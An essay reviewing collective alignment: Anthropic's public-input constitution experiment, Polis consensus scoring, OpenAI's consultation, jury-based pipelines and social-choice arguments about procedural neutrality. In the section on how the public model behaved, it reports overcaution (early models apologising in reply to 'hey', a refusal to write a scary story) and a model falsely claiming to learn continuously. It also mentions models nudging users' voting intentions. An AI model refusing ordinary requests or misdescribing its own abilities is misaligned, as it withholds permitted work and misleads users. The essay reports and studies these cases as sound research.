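The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had set with Anthropic beforehand. It removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible, and reworded others so that it could keep them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

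Much of this was routine, but some removals touched on real disagreements. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. But whether an assistant should report its users is a question about values, and it becomes a practical one once the assistant can send email. The moderators also rejected a proposal to bar people with criminal records from using AI.

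### Measuring consensus across groups

Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and the software fills in missing votes with the statement's average vote. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. It divides the map into two to five opinion groups, and found two in Anthropic's exercise.

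For each statement, the software estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree:

P = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted).

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from pushing it close to 0 or 1. The statement's consensus score is the product of these estimates across all groups. It resembles a Nash product, with agreement rates in place of gains. *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, presents the measure as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority", because one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low.

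Suppose the hundred people with a say in the hospital vote on its three policies, each agreeing with any policy they rate 45 or higher, and the software finds the two camps.

| | Estimate for camp 1 | Estimate for camp 2 | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46/47 = 0.98 | 1/57 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 1/47 = 0.02 | 56/57 = 0.98 | 0.02 |
| C | 46/47 = 0.98 | 56/57 = 0.98 | 0.96 |

C wins easily, and the sizes of the camps make little difference. If camp 1 had five members and camp 2 had 95, B would score 0.14 despite having the support of 95% of voters, while C would score 0.85.

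C's victory depends on where people draw the line between agreeing and disagreeing. If members of camp 1 agreed only with policies they rated at 50 or more, they would reject C, which they rate at 48. Its score would then fall to 0.02, the same as the other two. The measure doesn't require comparing utilities between people, but it counts grudging acceptance the same as enthusiasm.

The score also depends on how the software divides people up. Suppose most of the votes concerned some other topic, and each opinion group contained both camps in roughly their overall proportions. About 55% of each group would then agree with B, and its score would rise from 0.02 to about 0.30 even though no one had changed their vote. The number of groups matters too. A statement that 85% of every group accepts scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five.

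The voting itself favours agreement to some extent. Polis chooses which statement a participant sees next at random, but with weights. As Small and colleagues explain, a statement's weight is

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²,

where E measures how well the statement helps to place people on the map and N is the number of votes it has had. If two statements are otherwise alike, but 80% of voters agree with one and 40% with the other, the first is four times as likely to come up. E works in the opposite direction for statements that separate the groups well. Even so, an unpopular statement that doesn't separate them gets few chances to win anyone over.

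### A threshold borrowed from the company

To decide how much consensus a statement needed, the team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then added the public's statements, starting with those that had the most consensus, until they also had 95 ideas. This put the threshold at 0.723, which a statement reaches when about 85% of each of the two groups agrees with it. They chose this method mainly to reduce the risk that training would fail, since the algorithms had already worked with a document of about that length and density.

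The threshold was high enough to exclude more than half of the statements. The median score was 0.70, and even a statement supported by 84% of each group would have failed. Some of the excluded statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should have emotion", had little support in either group. "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) also failed for lack of overall agreement.

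Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both came from the team's own seed statements, although the two accounts call them public statements. The team had marked eight seed statements as potentially controversial, including others on free speech, marginalised communities and historical injustice. None of the eight is in the final constitution, although one principle deals with conspiracy theories in different words.

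A dispute can still arise when a constitution leaves out both sides of it. Under the finished constitution, the grader should prefer responses that respect human autonomy and responses that encourage the common good. When autonomy and the common good conflict, the model still has to favour one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, and that making them well "will need much more human input and care".

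In the hospital case, C can win only if somebody proposes it. If participants submitted only A and B, neither would come close to the threshold, and the constitution would contain nothing about assisted dying. The assistant would then respond according to its other training. As when a bargain fails, the result would be the default, which the developer would have set.

The team could also have kept every statement and had the grader apply each in proportion to its consensus score, an option Huang and colleagues mention. In the hospital case, the grader would apply C about 96% of the time and A and B about 2% each. Disputed statements would keep a little influence, but if the list had no compromise for a dispute, the side that scored slightly higher would still win.

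### How much agreement was there?

Huang and colleagues also measured how divided people were over each statement, using

1 − |share who agreed − share who disagreed|.

The result is 0 when everyone is on the same side and 1 when people split evenly. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. In the hospital example, A and B would each score 0.9. Huang and colleagues take the low median as a sign that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides".

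That seems too hopeful, because many of the statements, like the published codes of AI ethics, were general enough for people with opposed views to accept. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour and letting them discuss the statements together.

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, objects more broadly that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it treats agreement as a pattern for a computer to find instead of something people reach by talking. The leader of a Dutch civic association told her that his group gave up on Polis after one trial because the statements it had identified as consensus were not substantively connected. Connor relies mainly on media coverage and the developers' public remarks, so her evidence bears more on what the developers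 mean by consensus than on whether Polis leads to good decisions. But the public constitution reads a little like the list the Dutch group complained about. Its principles favor responses that are "more convenient" and "least scary" alongside responses that are less likely to threaten humanity.

### Turning statements into principles

Three team members separately merged similar statements from the public by hand, then settled their differences. They removed repetition because participants saw only some of the statements, so an idea might recur merely because several people had thought of it independently. Repetition gives an idea more weight in training, and Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better and that it is unsure whether it made the right choice.

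Next, the team reworded each statement as an instruction to the grader. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Most of the changes were small, but some altered the meaning. For example, the team merged one participant's statement that AI "should only be used as a tool for good" with two others into a principle favouring the response "most oriented towards the good". This shifted the demand from the people who use AI to the model itself. Participants didn't vote on the finished principles, so they had no chance to object.

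The public's constitution has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. The team judged that about half the concepts overlapped, although the seed statements probably account for part of the overlap. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity, on giving all sides of an issue and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also describes behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid. Some of Anthropic's principles have no close match in the public's version, such as not giving medical advice and choosing the response least objectionable if shared with children.

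### How the public's model behaved

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. It used the same prompts for both. It now thinks this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. Its first attempts produced models that answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful behaviour. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness comparisons less weight relative to the helpfulness ones. The company therefore decided how much weight either constitution would have relative to the judgements of its paid labellers.

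The public's principles did not make the model less capable. The table compares both models with Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size. Anthropic calculated the Elo ratings for helpfulness from people's choices between two models' answers, with Claude Instant set at zero.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
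| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |

The evidence on harmlessness is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues report ratings of 0 for the public model and 22 for the other, a gap they call only just significant. But they label the measure "Harmfulness" in their table, call it harmlessness in their text, and then interpret the gap as a difference in helpfulness. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. In any case, a 22-point gap would mean that people preferred one model about 53% of the time.

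The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, especially for disability and physical appearance. The public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

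OpinionQA, a test of political opinions, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans from different political groups. Both models' answers were somewhat closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. But the model trained on the public's principles resembled the American public less than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think that the principles about impartiality led it to decline more questions. People apparently wanted an AI that keeps its opinions to itself, even though they give their own opinions in surveys. Following the public's wishes can therefore make a model resemble the public less.

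The public model more readily answered contested questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landings were real, while the other model declined to take a view. On climate change, it first declined to judge, then reported the scientific consensus. It sometimes followed its principles too literally. It refused to write a very scary story about death, apparently because of the principle about being "least scary". A patient who wanted to talk frankly about dying might encounter the same reluctance. When asked whether it could learn new things, it falsely claimed to learn and improve continuously. The claim fit a principle about showing improvement but broke several about honesty.

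Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models diverged. The team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

### Advice rather than authority

The participants' votes affected the training of only a research model, which used the statements above the threshold. When Anthropic published the results, Claude still relied on the constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated.

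OpenAI has given the public a narrower role. People could suggest changes to its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, but the company decided which to accept. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of over 1,000 people around the world. The company compared their views with the Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and made some changes where they didn't. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the company turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

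More recent statements describe a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, calls collective alignment a public feedback mechanism, and OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes revising the Spec as "whole-of-OpenAI". In the hospital, this would be like asking all hundred people to comment on policy B and letting the administrators decide which comments to act on. Such consultation can reveal mistakes, and a company has good reason not to adopt every popular suggestion, but members of camp 1 have no guarantee that the administrators will act on their comments.

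### Juries of modelled people

A written constitution also becomes outdated over time. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) imagines that researchers had built powerful AI in 1956 and aligned it to the values of their time. If society kept relying on that AI, its values would hold back moral change. She proposes a three-stage system that developers can update cheaply.

1. The developer collects comparisons from many people and learns a few shared scoring functions. A weighted sum of these functions, with different weights for each person, predicts what that person would prefer.
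2. When the system has to respond, a language model writes several candidate answers. A jury made up of some of these personal models ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. As values change, the developer asks new people a small number of the original questions, fits weights for them and adds their models to the pool of jurors. The scoring functions stay the same.

Freedman's main voting rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. She prefers it because adding a near-copy of an existing answer doesn't change the result. She also tests Copeland's rule, the Borda count and plurality, which picks the option with the most first choices.

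If each of the hundred people at the hospital had a model on the jury, all four rules would choose B. The rules would disagree if camp 2 split as in the earlier example, with 45 people ranking the policies A, C, B, 35 ranking them B, A, C and 20 ranking them C, B, A. Plurality and the Borda count would then choose A, instant-runoff voting would choose B, and Copeland's rule would produce a three-way tie. The choice of jurors also affects the result. With the original two camps, a jury of 11 drawn at random from the hundred would have a majority from camp 1, and so choose A, a little over a third of the time.

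Freedman tested the pipeline on invented people from three centuries. For example, she made 75% of the sixteenth-century group traditionalists and 70% of the twenty-first-century group progressives. She found that the choice of jury and voting rule could substantially change the outcome. Since she set the values herself, the test shows that the parts work together, but not that the method can follow real moral change. Keeping the scoring functions fixed could make such change hard to follow. If the first participants had never disagreed about assisted dying, the functions might not distinguish the two sides when the disagreement appeared later.

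The pipeline gives people more power than the surveys do in one respect, because the jury's choice is the answer the user gets. But models vote on people's behalf, in cases those people never hear about, and the developer selects the jurors and the voting rule. Freedman argues that an explicit vote is at least easier to inspect and adjust than a single reward model fitted to everyone's pooled feedback.

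### Can constitutional training be democratic?

The philosophers Schuster and Kilov argue that methods such as RLHF and constitutional AI are not democratic and so cannot make a system's values legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that this confuses the normative problem of deciding which values a system should follow with the technical problem of making it follow them. Constitutional AI addresses the technical problem, and the training would work the same way whether a committee of philosophers or everyone affected wrote the constitution. In their view, voting, deliberation and selection by lot can be democratic ways of writing a constitution, if done properly.

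The reply is right about the technique, as the experiment illustrates: Anthropic trained two models in the same way on lists with very different authors. But it doesn't show that any particular exercise was fair. Huang and colleagues describe their method as one possible approach to a fair process because every participant could vote and contribute statements. They avoid claiming that the result is the will of the American public. Participants had no say over who took part, which statements the moderators removed, where the threshold was set or what happened to the finished list. People in a democracy can usually contest at least some decisions of this kind.

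Steingrüber and Baum doubt that public input is enough. If nobody can prove which values are correct, a developer can't justify its choice by showing that it is correct. Democratic methods are supposed to provide a political justification instead, because the people affected had a say. They think the most promising version of this argument is that democratic input prevents illegitimate coercion. But this version succeeds only if a system's values can coerce its users, that coercion would otherwise be illegitimate, a democratic process would make it legitimate, and relying on experts could not.

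The first condition depends on circumstances. Policy A hardly coerces a patient who can easily consult a doctor or a different assistant. The case that it is coercive is much stronger if the hospital's assistant is the patient's only source of information. This may be why Steingrüber and Baum want safeguards against monopolies in AI, along with a combination of expert judgement and public participation.

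Another argument for democratic methods is that large groups tend to be right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But the theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated democratic methods.

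The normative and technical problems were harder to separate in practice than the reply suggests. Anthropic's training method influenced the length of the public's constitution, the wording of its principles and the removal of repeated ideas. The company's prompts determined which situations those principles applied to. Anthropic also doubted that outsiders could have trained the models without close help from the method's developers. A citizens' assembly that wrote its own constitution would still need a company to put it into effect.

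## The charge that choosing a procedure already takes a side

The procedures described so far give the hospital's two camps very different results. The table compares them, with all payoffs on the original scale. For the bargaining solutions, each camp gets 0 if the two fail to agree, except where the fallback is a random draw.

| Procedure | Policy | Utilities (camp 1, camp 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare sum | B | (0, 100) |
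| Welfare sum, camp 1's ratings × 1.5 | A | (100, 0) |
| Borda count, which RLHF scores follow | B | (0, 100) |
| Majority vote or maximal lottery | B | (0, 100) |
| Veil of ignorance, Harsanyi's chooser | B | (0, 100) |
| Random dictatorship | 45% A, 55% B | (45, 55) |
| Nash solution, weighted by head-count | C | (48, 56) |
| Nash solution with a random draw as the fallback | 98% C, 2% B | (46.8, 57.1) |
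| Consensus score across opinion groups | C | (48, 56) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 93% C, 7% A | (51.9, 51.9) |
| Veil of ignorance, maximin chooser | 93% C, 7% A | (51.9, 51.9) |

Anyone who knows the camps' ratings can choose a procedure for the result it will produce. An administrator who favours B can propose a majority vote, one who favours C can propose a bargain, and both can claim to be fair to everyone. Critics therefore charge that choosing the procedure amounts to choosing the winner, and that a fair procedure only moves the partisan choice to an earlier stage, where fewer people notice it.

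### Three decisions that designers can't hand over

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a general version of this argument against AI systems that take their ethics from society as a whole. Designers of such a system must decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to the system, because any method it used to make them would already have answers built in. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in countries such as the United States, where men voted on whether women could vote.

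His examples of standing include children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity, and future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive. The hospital would face the same problem on a smaller scale if it also treated patients from a neighbouring district and 20 people from there asked for a say. If 16 of them sided with camp 1, the camps would have 61 and 59 members, and a majority vote would select A instead of B.

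On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses. The discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future matter more than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked her how she ought to drive would save energy. Similarly, the hospital could ask people what its assistant should tell patients in general or what it should tell their own mother, and neither is obviously the right question. If ten members of camp 2 answered the question about their mother as camp 1 does, A would win by 55 to 45.

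The table above illustrates the third decision, since the same people with the same ratings can get almost any outcome from B to an even split.

Baum concludes that designers who use a procedure still have to make ethical decisions, and that the procedure at most reduces how far they impose their own views. He thinks this is only a weak argument for such procedures, because a designer who has to defend these decisions could defend an ethical theory directly. But the reduction can be large. In the standing and measurement examples, the majority vote switches from giving camp 1 nothing to giving it everything. Under the Nash solution, weighted by head-count, camp 1's payoff rises only from 48 to about 51 with the extra people and to 55 with the different question. Designers still influence a bargain, especially through the default that applies if it fails, but their decisions about standing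 and measurement give them far less control over it than over a vote.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree that combining people's judgements relocates moral choices rather than avoiding them. They add that these choices are often hidden inside a trained model, as with the selection of labellers in RLHF. Their conclusion is milder than Seth Baum's, because they don't reject such methods but want developers to state their assumptions openly and let people challenge them.

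### Who drafts the options and who counts as a party

Bargaining depends heavily on someone proposing a compromise. If C isn't on the agenda, the camps can only divide the probability between A and B, so their utilities add up to 100. The Nash solution weighted by head-count is then 45% A and 55% B, the same as a random draw. If each camp counts as one party, the split is 50% each. An administrator could therefore turn a bargain into a lottery by leaving out C, without any change in people's preferences.

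There is a limit to what the agenda can do, however. Suppose some agreement gave camp 1 a utility of *x*. Shifting a little probability from that agreement to A changes the logarithm of the weighted Nash product at a rate of

0.45 × (100 − x)/x − 0.55 = 45/x − 1,

which is positive whenever *x* is below 45. An agreement that gives camp 1 less than 45 therefore can't have the highest product. By the same reasoning, camp 2 always gets at least 55. This holds whatever other options someone adds or removes, as long as A and B stay on the agenda and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). A majority vote guarantees camp 1 nothing.

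The result also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose camp 2 consists of two traditions, one secular and one religious, that support B for different reasons. If each tradition in the hospital has equal weight, camp 1's share falls to a third.

| Weights | Nash solution without C | Nash solution with C |
|---|---|---|
| One share per person | 45% A, 55% B | C |
| One share per camp | 50% A, 50% B | 96% C, 4% A |
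| One share per tradition | 33% A, 67% B | 76% C, 24% B |

All three weightings treat something equally. Baum notes that each US state has two senators whatever its population, to protect small states, while a strict rule of one vote per person lets a majority override a minority's interests. Choosing whether to give people or traditions equal weight is partly a judgment about what matters, and the camps may disagree about it.

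### Letting the camps choose the rule

The hospital could avoid picking a procedure itself by letting the two camps pick one. Suppose the candidates are a majority vote, the head-count-weighted Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and a random draw. Each camp ranks them by what it would get from each:

- Camp 1: Kalai–Smorodinsky (51.9), Nash (48), random draw (45), majority vote (0)
- Camp 2: majority vote (100), Nash (56), random draw (55), Kalai–Smorodinsky (51.9)

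They now need a rule for choosing the rule, and the obvious candidates are the same four.

| Rule used to choose | What it selects | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Majority vote | (0, 100) |
| Nash solution | Nash solution | (48, 56) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 73% Nash solution, 27% majority vote | (35.1, 67.8) |
| Random draw | 45% Kalai–Smorodinsky, 55% majority vote | (23.3, 78.3) |

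The camps still have no agreed way to choose, because each rule leads to a different result. Moving up another level would raise the same question. If the camps used a random draw to choose the rule, it would never pick the random draw, since neither camp ranks it first. Camp 1 would also get just over half of what it would get from a simple draw between policies.

The Nash solution selects itself only if the camps would still get 0 each without an agreement. Another possible disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, which gives each party its worst outcome. Among these four rules, camp 1's worst outcome is 0, from a majority vote, and camp 2's is 51.9, from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution then selects a lottery with a 49% chance of itself and a 51% chance of a majority vote, which is worth 23.6 to camp 1 and 78.3 to camp 2.

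### Koray's theorem on rules that choose themselves

In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, the economist Semih Koray (2000) investigated which voting rules always select themselves. He considered rules that take each voter's ranking of a finite list of options, without ties, and pick exactly one option. In his test, voters rank a rule and its rivals by the option each would pick, and the rule is then applied to those rankings. Voters are indifferent between rules that would pick the same option, so the rule passes if it selects itself under at least one way of breaking such ties. A rule is universally self-selective if it passes for every set of rankings of the options and against every finite set of rivals.

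Koray's theorem concerns rules that are neutral between options and unanimous, meaning they pick any option everyone ranks first. With at least three options, such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is a dictatorship.

Passing the test on one occasion is easy. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example in which 19 voters rank four candidates, and four well-known voting rules each pick a different one. The voters then rank the rules in the same order as the candidates those rules pick, so every rule selects itself.

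Passing every time is much harder. In another of their examples, two voters rank five options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and a third ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. The Borda count picks *b*, by 9 points to *a*'s 8. A dictatorship, which always follows the first voter, picks *a*. If the three voters use the Borda count to choose between these two rules, the first two vote for the dictatorship because they prefer *a*, so the Borda count selects the dictatorship instead of itself.

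Koray and Slinko think the original test is too strict because it includes rival rules that no society would consider. They exclude inefficient rules, which sometimes pick an option although everyone prefers another. Under their conditions, this lets only one more kind of rule pass. Such a rule discards any option if everyone prefers another, then picks the remaining option that a particular voter likes least. Excluding rivals doesn't end the regress either, since someone has to decide which ones to exclude.

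The theorem doesn't cover the Nash solution, which uses ratings and lotteries instead of rankings alone. With a fixed disagreement point, the Nash solution always selects itself, because its result has the highest product of all feasible results, including those of rival rules. The welfare sum on a fixed scale also always selects itself, because its result has the highest sum. In the hospital, one selects C and the other B, so the camps can't use self-selection to decide which rule to accept.

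People must therefore adopt some rule for other reasons. This is a problem for anyone who claims that a procedure can justify itself, but it doesn't favour the alternatives. A developer who builds in a moral theory also has to say what entitles it to choose that theory for everyone.

### Rules that stay in place

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studies whether a rule for making yes-or-no decisions can survive when the group also uses it to vote on replacing it. Each person prefers the rule under which she expects to get her way more often.

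Suppose five people decide by majority vote, and each is equally likely to be for or against any proposal. Each gets her way whenever at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens about 69% of the time. If three of them voted to exclude the other two, each of the three would get her way 75% of the time. They have the votes to do it, so they could use majority rule to end the equal treatment it gives voters.

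Gafni proves that if people have such expectations and indifferent voters might vote either way, only a dictatorship is sure to last. The proof covers all rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal and a unanimous vote always decides. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson had earlier reached a more encouraging result, but they compared only rules that count everyone equally, from simple majority to unanimity. They found that simple majority is the only stable one when the same rule governs ordinary decisions and its own replacement. So majority rule can last if something outside it prevents a majority from changing whose votes count. A committee that oversees an assistant and votes on its own membership would lack that protection.

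Gafni assumes that voters don't look beyond the next change of rule, though he also considers voters who do. If three people expected that two of them would later exclude the third, they might keep the original rule.

### What equal voice takes for granted

Most of these procedures treat people as separate individuals with an equal say, a starting point that some people reject. Someone may believe that a family should decide together about a dying parent, with its elders speaking for it, or that scripture has an authority on matters of life and death that no vote can override. Giving her one vote in a hundred doesn't respect her view of how such decisions should be made, because she rejects deciding them by vote.

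In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) study systems that repeatedly choose an action affecting several people. They call a policy procedurally fair if its probabilities can be divided into equal shares, one per person, with each share going only to that person's favourite actions. They openly base this equal voice on human dignity, Rawls's pure procedural justice and Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection.

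In the hospital, only the lottery that random dictatorship produces meets this definition. Caiata and colleagues also score policies from 0 to 1 by how much of people's shares they honour. Always following B scores 0.55, because it honours the shares of everyone in camp 2. Always following C scores 0, because C is nobody's favourite, although all hundred people prefer it to the fair lottery. Caiata and colleagues accept such results. They think a good second choice can compensate someone for losing influence but can't replace that influence. They also report proofs that different notions of fairness conflict, so choosing between them requires a value judgement. A member of either camp who would rather have C than a share of the decision has good reason to reject this definition of fairness.

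Bargaining allows compromise, but it assumes that people are willing to trade. Camp 1's rating of C, for instance, equates it with a gamble that could lead to B. Someone who regards the prohibition on killing as sacred might refuse any gamble that included B, however small its chance, and no finite rating can express that refusal. Baum points out that if two people hold opposed values of this kind, a system that measures strength of feeling would find infinite strength on both sides. Capping the ratings, as the hospital example does, lets the system reach a decision but misrepresents both people.

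The options offered can also frame the dispute. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that AI systems can represent diverse preferences and still impose one account of what the preferences are about. He calls this ontological flattening, in which a system turns a contested idea into a fixed category, treats the category as neutral and gives the people affected no effective way to challenge it. In one of his cases, people who rated city streets connected inclusivity with acceptance, safety and belonging, but a model trained on their ratings could shift the word's meaning towards how a street looks. In another, participants chose between images of public spaces, and majority voting turned their judgements into simple preferences. They had often answered that neither image was better, which might have meant uncertainty, a balanced trade-off or disagreement.

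Mushkani presents these cases, which come from his own research projects, as illustrations rather than proof, but the hospital's three policies fit the pattern. All three assume that an assistant should respond when a patient raises assisted dying, and they differ only in how. A person might think that a machine should always fetch a nurse at that point, or that patients ask mainly because the hospital has underfunded its palliative care. That person could rate A, B and C honestly, but the ratings would not show what they think the problem is.

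### Neutral reasons and unequal results

A defender can reply that the comparison of results at the start doesn't count against procedural neutrality, which requires a neutral justification for the procedure, not neutral effects. Someone can support a majority vote because it counts people equally, without assuming that either camp is right about assisted dying.

Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that neutrality of effect may not be desirable. He describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several language models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. If the better arguments were on one side, a model trained to have no effect on votes would have to hide them or argue against them. Stray thinks it matters more whether the model persuades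 people fairly.

This reply answers the simpler version of the charge if the reasons people give are their real ones. An administrator who looked up the results first and chose majority rule because of them has no neutral justification, even if she claims to be committed to majority rule. It helps to choose one rule for many disputes before knowing how each will turn out. If ten hospitals had the same dispute and camp 1 were larger in four of them, majority voting would select A in four hospitals and B in six. Choosing majority voting would no longer amount to choosing B, though someone who favoured B and knew these numbers would still have a reason to support it.

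On this reply, procedures still produce winners and losers. The reply also does little to answer the deeper version of the charge, because the claim that people should count equally is itself a moral reason that some traditions reject.

### Which procedures both camps could accept

Even if no procedure is neutral, some may be acceptable to more people than others. Suppose the camps choose from the earlier four rules and a fifth, worth (46.8, 57.1), which is the Nash solution with a random draw as the fallback. Each camp may strike out the rule it likes least. Camp 1 strikes out the majority vote and camp 2 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both camps prefer either Nash solution to the random draw, so they drop the draw too, which leaves the two Nash solutions.

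That leaves two versions of the Nash solution, which differ by about one point for each camp. The camps still disagree about which version to use, but the choice between a majority vote and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution made a difference of about 50 points to each. The charge that picking the procedure picks the winner is still true here, but it matters much less.

People may also accept a result they dislike if they had a proper hearing. Caiata and colleagues cite research in psychology and economics that found people care about the process as well as the result. They describe a woman who went to court over a traffic ticket. The judge dismissed the case without listening to her evidence, and she left angry although she had won.

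Striking out rules is itself a procedure, and whether people accept it still depends on the alternative. If the hospital already decides by majority vote, camp 2 has little reason to take part, since it would give up 100 points for about 56. Someone who objects to bargaining over killing wouldn't take part either. The reply therefore justifies only rules that people willing to compromise can share, which falls short of neutrality towards everyone.

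### Measuring neutrality by equal approval

Stray treats neutrality as something that developers can measure and improve, even if they never fully achieve it. He proposes judging a model's answers on controversial questions by "maximum equal approval". Researchers would show a possible answer to people on each side and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others. The best answer is the one that the most people approve of, provided that the same percentage approves on each side. Developers could then train a model to predict these judgements and use its predictions to improve the answers, much as RLHF uses a reward model.

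Suppose the hospital tests three versions of the text its assistant would use under policy C. The first is approved by 85% of camp 1 and 40% of camp 2, the second by 62% of each camp, and the third by 75% of camp 1 and 70% of camp 2. If approval has to be exactly equal, the hospital must choose the second version, although more people in both camps approve of the third. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which would favor the third version. This seems the better reading, since lowering approval in both camps to make it equal benefits nobody.

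The measure doesn't use head-counts, so a camp of five would have as much influence as a camp of 95. It also doesn't require either side to like the policy. A member of camp 1 can think the text describes her view fairly and still think the hospital shouldn't offer a referral. So the measure can help the hospital explain both sides under C, but it can't show whether the hospital should adopt C.

Stray acknowledges several limits. On the most divisive questions, equal approval might peak at a low level, perhaps 20% on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, because people tend to see even balanced coverage of such topics as biased. Someone also has to decide which positions count as sides, and surveying more than three to five groups may be impractical. People could manipulate the system by making a position look more popular than it is, or they could exaggerate their objections. If part of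 camp 2 rejected every text that didn't favour B, approval of the balanced texts would fall even though they were no less fair.

The proposal remains untested. Stray used a small language model to generate three answers about Gaza and judged which was probably best, but didn't survey people about them. He says that AI systems "can't and shouldn't be value-free", and bases equal approval on the equal dignity of people who hold different views. So he gives up complete neutrality for a standard that researchers can test.

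### Revision and appeal

If the first choice of procedure can't be neutral, people should at least be able to correct it. Mushkani wants them to have authority over a system's categories, evidence and methods of combining views, not only its answers. He distinguishes consulting people from giving them a right to decide, to pause or veto a release, or to appeal to a named person who must respond. With these rights, someone who thought the hospital's three policies failed to address the real issue could demand a fourth, and the hospital would have to answer her.

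This remedy can reduce the harm from a bad choice, but the rules for revision also favor one side. A high threshold for change, for example, protects whichever policy came first. Suppose the hospital starts with B and requires a two-thirds majority to change policy. Camp 1 would have to win over 22 people to adopt A, but only six if a simple majority were enough. If the hospital had started with A instead, camp 2's majority of 55 would be 12 votes short of the two thirds needed to adopt B.

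Gafni also warns that a separate, stricter rule for constitutional changes may protect less than it seems to. Whoever controls budgets and appointments under the ordinary rule may be able to ensure that the stricter one has no effect in practice. The same could happen if a public body had the right to revise an assistant's principles but the company controlled the training.

Some mistakes also can't be undone. A policy revised next year comes too late for a patient who wanted to discuss assisted dying in the last week of her life. Future generations, whom Baum worries about most, can't appeal against decisions made before they exist.

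Mushkani accepts that openness to revision has limits. He would exclude demands that deny other people equal standing or erase their legal rights, as long as the exclusion is public and open to appeal. So although his proposal aims to leave more questions open than the others do, it still has to settle in advance which kinds of demands to exclude.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, defend fair procedures without claiming that such procedures are free of moral assumptions. They criticise two common goals for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both goals give too little guidance when several parties are involved and do not adequately address the need to justify a system to the people it affects. They propose that developers align AI systems with principles that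 come from fair processes, which they think can provide this justification in a society where people disagree about values.

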